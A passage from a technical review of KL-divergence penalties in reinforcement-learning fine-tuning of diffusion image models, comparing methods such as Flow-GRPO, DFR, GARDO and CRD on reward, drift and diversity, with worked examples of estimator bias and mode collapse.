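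The KL to the data is different because the denoising loss compares the model with encoded images and ignores whatever the encoder and decoder lose. A latent model could match the encoded data perfectly and still draw small text badly because the decoder cannot reproduce it. In pixel space, the KL may be infinite, since decoded images cover only a lower-dimensional surface in the space of all possible images.

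Likelihoods of latents also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Early versions of Stable Diffusion encode a 512 × 512 image as 16,384 numbers. Halving these numbers, then doubling them before decoding, would raise every log density by 16,384 × log 2, or about 11,400 nats, without changing any image. The KL divergence doesn't change, because both log densities rise equally, but the likelihoods of two models with different encoders can't be meaningfully compared without a correction.

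### Noise in the estimate

Even an unbiased estimate of a log-ratio gives a biased ratio. If the estimate has a normal error e with mean zero and standard deviation s, then

E[exp(e)] = exp(s²/2)

The average ratio is inflated by a factor of 1.65 at s = 1 and 7.4 at s = 2. This inflation affects ratios such as FPO's, but not estimates of the KL.

Clipping limits the largest ratios but does not remove the problem. Suppose the true ratio is 1 and the algorithm clips outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. With s = 1, 84% of the estimated ratios fall outside that range, so noise would cause most of the clipping.

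Averaging over more noise levels and noise draws reduces the inflation. Four independent draws halve s, which lowers the inflation from 1.65 to 1.13, and sixteen lower it to 1.03. Using the same draws for both models requires no extra computation and removes much of the error while the models are similar, because both losses share most of it. It removes less as the models diverge during training.

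## Does a small penalty keep samples diverse and realistic?

Developers limit the KL to keep samples realistic and diverse. Passaro and colleagues object that the velocity anchor controls realism and diversity only indirectly, because it penalises changes in how the network generates samples even when the distribution of finished samples stays the same.

Rotation is a simple example, as it was for corrections to the starting noise. Let the data be a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, with the noising process dx = −x/2 dt + dw, so that the true score is −x at every time. Suppose fine-tuning adds a vector to the network's output that is perpendicular to x and 0.1 times as long. Both samplers then rotate the samples around the origin, which leaves their distribution unchanged. Over T = 10, the path KL is 0.1 nats, while the endpoint KL is zero.

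This overestimate would be harmless if training found the best trajectories to each sample. But because the usual anchor uses re-noised samples and a constant weight, it tracks the endpoint KL even less closely than the path KL does.

### Turning a property of the distribution into a reward

Passaro and colleagues' method, Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR), adds a penalty R on the distribution of finished samples:

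maximise E_p[ r(x) ] − λ R(p) − β KL(p || p_ref)

Diversity is a property of a set of images, but policy-gradient training needs a score for each image. DFR gets this score from the first variation of R, written δR/δp(x), which is the rate at which R rises when the model gives slightly more probability to x. Each sample's effective reward is

r_eff(x) = r(x) − λ δR/δp(x)

The optimum is a tilted distribution with r_eff in place of r. Since r_eff depends on the distribution itself, the optimum has no closed form, and training recomputes r_eff from each new group of samples.

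The paper tests three penalties. One uses DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity, which turns each image into a feature vector z of length one. The penalty R is half the squared length of the average z, so it is largest when all the images look alike. The added reward is −z(x) · E_p[z]. If 75% of the images are of one kind and 25% of another, and the two kinds have feature vectors at right angles, the common kind gets −0.75 and the rare kind −0.25, so this reward pushes training towards the rare kind.

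The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty compares distances between samples. Its added reward is

r_MMD(x) = E_{x′ ~ p} ‖x − x′‖^b − E_{y ~ p_ref} ‖x − y‖^b, with b between 0 and 2

The first term favours images unlike the model's other images, and the second favours images close to those of the pretrained model. The MMD version uses the image model's own latents and needs no other network. The third penalty is a Fréchet distance, which compares the mean and covariance of features from the model's images with those from the pretrained model's images.

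DFR keeps the velocity anchor for stability and to limit drift, so the experiments test the new penalty only in combination with the anchor.

### Results at matched reward

Passaro and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with RAM, with and without a DFR term, using three random seeds. They compared the first checkpoints to reach a given reward, because reward hacking grows during training. They measured drift as the Fréchet distance between 64 images for a prompt and 64 from the pretrained model. They measured diversity as the average DreamSim distance between images for the same prompt. The table gives results at a score of 0.96 on each task, with RAM at its best β.

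| Method | GenEval drift | GenEval diversity | OCR drift | OCR diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| RAM, anchor only | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| DFR, MMD | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| DFR, Fréchet | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| DFR, DreamSim | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

The paper reports up to 29% more diversity and up to 12% less drift, but no single version achieved both. The DreamSim version raised diversity on GenEval by 29% and lowered drift there by less than 5%. It also trained on a quantity similar to the diversity metric, although the metric used a part of DreamSim that training did not. The MMD version's 13% gain on GenEval is more convincing because its reward involves no image encoder.

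Tuning the anchor also helped. At a GenEval score of 0.95, raising β from 1 to 3 increased RAM's diversity from 0.163 to 0.184 and cut drift from 133 to 113. At β = 4, RAM no longer reached 0.95. DFR therefore did better than tuning the anchor could, but even the DreamSim version lost a quarter of the pretrained model's diversity on GenEval.

Low drift did not guarantee high diversity either. A Flow-GRPO checkpoint had a drift of 114, close to RAM's 113 at β = 3, but its diversity was only 0.155.

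### Training with and without the KL term

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the same image model with and without the path KL, and their results show that the penalty has an effect. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* lists these results beside those of its own method, CRD. The last three columns are quality scores that training did not use, measured on a separate set of varied prompts.

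| Model | Task score | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.63 GenEval, 0.59 OCR | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO without KL | 0.95 GenEval | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL | 0.95 GenEval | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| CRD | 0.93 GenEval | 5.44 | 0.98 | 22.48 |
| Flow-GRPO without KL | 0.93 OCR | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL | 0.92 OCR | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
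| CRD | 0.92 OCR | 5.33 | 0.87 | 22.40 |

Flow-GRPO reached about the same task score with the KL term as without it and kept much more of its image quality, although training took longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to stopping training early.

When PickScore was the reward, training without the KL term did not lower image quality, but diversity collapsed. Quality scores can't detect this collapse because they are computed one image at a time, so a model that produces nearly the same good picture for every seed still scores well.

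### Penalising some samples more than others

He et al. compare runs of equal length, which shows how much the penalty lowers performance. The table gives their GenEval results after 2,000 steps. HPSv3 is a learned model of human preference that they did not use in training.

| Method | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
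| GRPO, β = 0.01, rewards not standardised | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without its diversity bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Penalising every sample preserved diversity almost completely but limited the score to 0.81. GARDO penalises only the roughly 10% of samples with the most uncertain rewards. It calculates a sample's uncertainty as the share of the batch the sample beats on the training reward, minus the average share it beats on two other reward models. A sample that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 40% and 50% on the others has an uncertainty of 0.50.

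Without the diversity bonus, GARDO kept the score of 0.95 and recovered about 70% of the diversity that unpenalised training had lost. The bonus multiplies a good image's advantage by the image's distance from the most similar image in its group. Diversity rose above the pretrained model's level because of this bonus, so the rise is not evidence for the KL term.

GARDO also replaces the reference with the current model when the KL passes a threshold or after a set number of steps. A small penalty then means only that the model is close to a recent copy of itself. If the mean of a unit-variance Gaussian moves by one standard deviation between resets, the KL reaches 0.5 nats each time. After ten moves in the same direction, the KL from the original is 50 nats, although the ten separate KLs add up to only 5. The damage was slight in one longer run. Between 600 and 1,400 steps of OCR training,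 the text score rose from 0.92 to 0.96, HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity fell from 21.60 to 21.03.

Weakening the penalty also let the model learn things the pretrained one could rarely do. He et al. trained models on prompts for one to nine objects, then tested them on prompts for ten. The pretrained model succeeded 1% of the time. Models trained with GRPO succeeded 9% of the time at β = 0.04, 27% at β = 0.01 and 28% with no penalty. The model trained with GARDO succeeded 38% of the time.

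*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (CRD) instead varies the penalty with each sample's reward. It penalises departures from a fixed reference, the pretrained model with classifier-free guidance, and multiplies the penalty's weight by the sample's reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An image with a text score of 0.2 therefore gets a fifth of the penalty weight of an image with a perfect score. This is meant to let poor samples change quickly while keeping good ones from drifting towards the reward model's mistakes.

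In CRD's ablations, a larger anchor weight generally improved image quality but slowed training, and the adaptive weight sped up training with little visible loss of quality. These findings are based on reward curves and example images. The quality scores in the main comparison rate images one at a time, so they provide little evidence about diversity.

### A weight that did not transfer

The best weight for the penalty can differ widely between models. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL by passing the reward's gradient back through the last sampling step. Their penalty was the squared difference between the noise predictions of the fine-tuned and original networks, and they tried weights from 0.1 to 50. SDXL produced good images at a weight of 10,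 but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Each setting took 32 GPU hours to train, so finding the right weight for a new model took a lot of compute.

Jena and colleagues also argue that the penalty should vary between steps, because early, noisy steps determine what kind of picture will appear and later ones fill in details. They therefore leave the penalty out of training and mix the two networks' scores during generation, relying on the pretrained network at first and on the fine-tuned one at the end. Users can then choose the balance without retraining. In more than 1,500 votes from 36 people, this method beat unpenalised fine-tuning on diversity and quality, though the vote did not include a model trained with the KL penalty.

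*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar preference into training. It multiplies the reward at step t by γ^(t−1), with γ below 1, and leaves the KL weight unchanged. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the reward at the noisiest step counts for 0.6% of its full value, so the KL term dominates there. The paper reports higher rewards with diversity preserved on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

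Liu and colleagues instead tune the weight so that the measured KL stays small and nearly constant during training. None of these methods gives a weight that works in every setting. With the same model and algorithm, Passaro and colleagues needed β = 2 for RAM to reach 0.96 on GenEval, but RAM got its best OCR results with β = 5.

### An exact KL can also permit collapse

A better surrogate might not keep samples diverse, because even the distribution that maximises the exact objective can concentrate on a few kinds of sample when β is small. Suppose a prompt has eight equally likely kinds of picture, and one has a reward 0.05 higher than the rest. At β = 0.1, the tilted distribution produces that kind 19% of the time. At β = 0.01, it does so 95% of the time. The KL is then 1.8 nats, so the penalty subtracts only 0.018 from the objective even though most of the variety is gone.

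GX-Chen and colleagues describe this as mode collapse by design. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula for the optimum to argue that collapse cannot happen, because the optimum gives every outcome some probability if the reference does. The two claims use different meanings of collapse. In the example, each of the other seven kinds keeps a probability of 0.6%, but someone who generates four pictures has an 83% chance of seeing only the favoured kind.

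*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising the average reward, which favours the best outcome, and argues that the KL term only counteracts this effect. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability of producing it. For a diffusion model, this would again require p_θ(x_0).

A reverse KL does penalise a policy for collapsing to one mode, although *TMPO* (2026) says it does not. An outcome that the policy never produces adds nothing to the KL sum, but the remaining outcomes then add more. If the policy drops seven of eight equally likely kinds of sample, the KL is log 8 ≈ 2.08 nats. When β is 0.01, however, the penalty is only about 0.02, so a small gain in reward can outweigh it.

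TMPO also cites Pinsker's inequality, which shows how small a KL must be to guarantee diversity:

|p(S) − p_ref(S)| ≤ √(KL/2), for any set of images S

The inequality holds for both directions of the KL. At 0.02 nats, no kind of picture's share of the samples can change by more than 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so the inequality gives no guarantee.

Successful fine-tuning rules out a very small KL. If a model's average GenEval score rises from 0.63 to 0.95, the KL must be at least 0.29 nats, which is the KL divergence of a 95% pass rate from a 63% pass rate. At that KL, Pinsker's inequality allows the probability of any outcome to change by up to 38 percentage points. Diversity may survive such a change, but the KL value alone cannot guarantee it.

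### A poor surrogate or a poor objective?

The exact objective cannot explain some of these failures. Raising β moves its optimum closer to the pretrained model, so a large penalty should never produce broken pictures. But Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at large penalty weights in Jena and colleagues' runs, which suggests that the surrogate or the optimiser was responsible.

Images with equal rewards offer another way to tell the difference, because the exact optimum preserves their relative proportions from the pretrained model. In Flow-GRPO's OCR task, every image with perfectly spelled text scores 1. If a model trained with a KL penalty produces perfectly spelled images that are much less varied than the pretrained model's, the exact objective is not responsible. Developers could check this by generating images with the pretrained model, discarding the misspelled ones and measuring the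 diversity of the rest. The overall diversity figures above are not enough to tell, because correct images may already be less varied than incorrect ones.

Learned rewards such as PickScore rarely give two images exactly the same score, so the exact objective can favour one kind of good image over another because of a trivial difference. Jena and colleagues prove that, with no KL term, the optimum is a single best image. This result predicts the collapse that Liu and colleagues saw with PickScore and no penalty, so we can't judge the quality of their surrogate from that collapse.

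*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses distributions with known densities, so it can compute the KL exactly instead of relying on a surrogate. In its toy example, a model shifts away from a Gaussian reference and also places 5% of its samples in an unrealistic cluster six standard deviations away. With a shift of 0.3, the cluster raises the reverse KL from 0.043 to 0.745, but the forward KL only from 0.043 to 0.094. With a shift of 2, the cluster raises the reverse KL from 2.00 to 2.62, which is easy to mistake for the effect of a slightly larger shift. A small share of unrealistic samples can therefore be hard to detect even from an exact KL value.

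The run by He and colleagues at β = 0.01 produced highly diverse images, but it is weak evidence about the exact objective. At that β, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an image's odds by 22,000, so the exact optimum would score almost perfectly on any prompt that the pretrained model sometimes gets right. The run stopped at a score of 0.81, so it was probably far from that optimum.

Ye and colleagues saw noise textures while the path KL stayed flat, which could mean either that the anchor is a poor surrogate for the exact KL or that the exact KL is itself too weak. DFR's gains also fit both explanations. Its added term acts directly on finished samples, which would help in the first case, but it also changes the optimum, which would help in the second.
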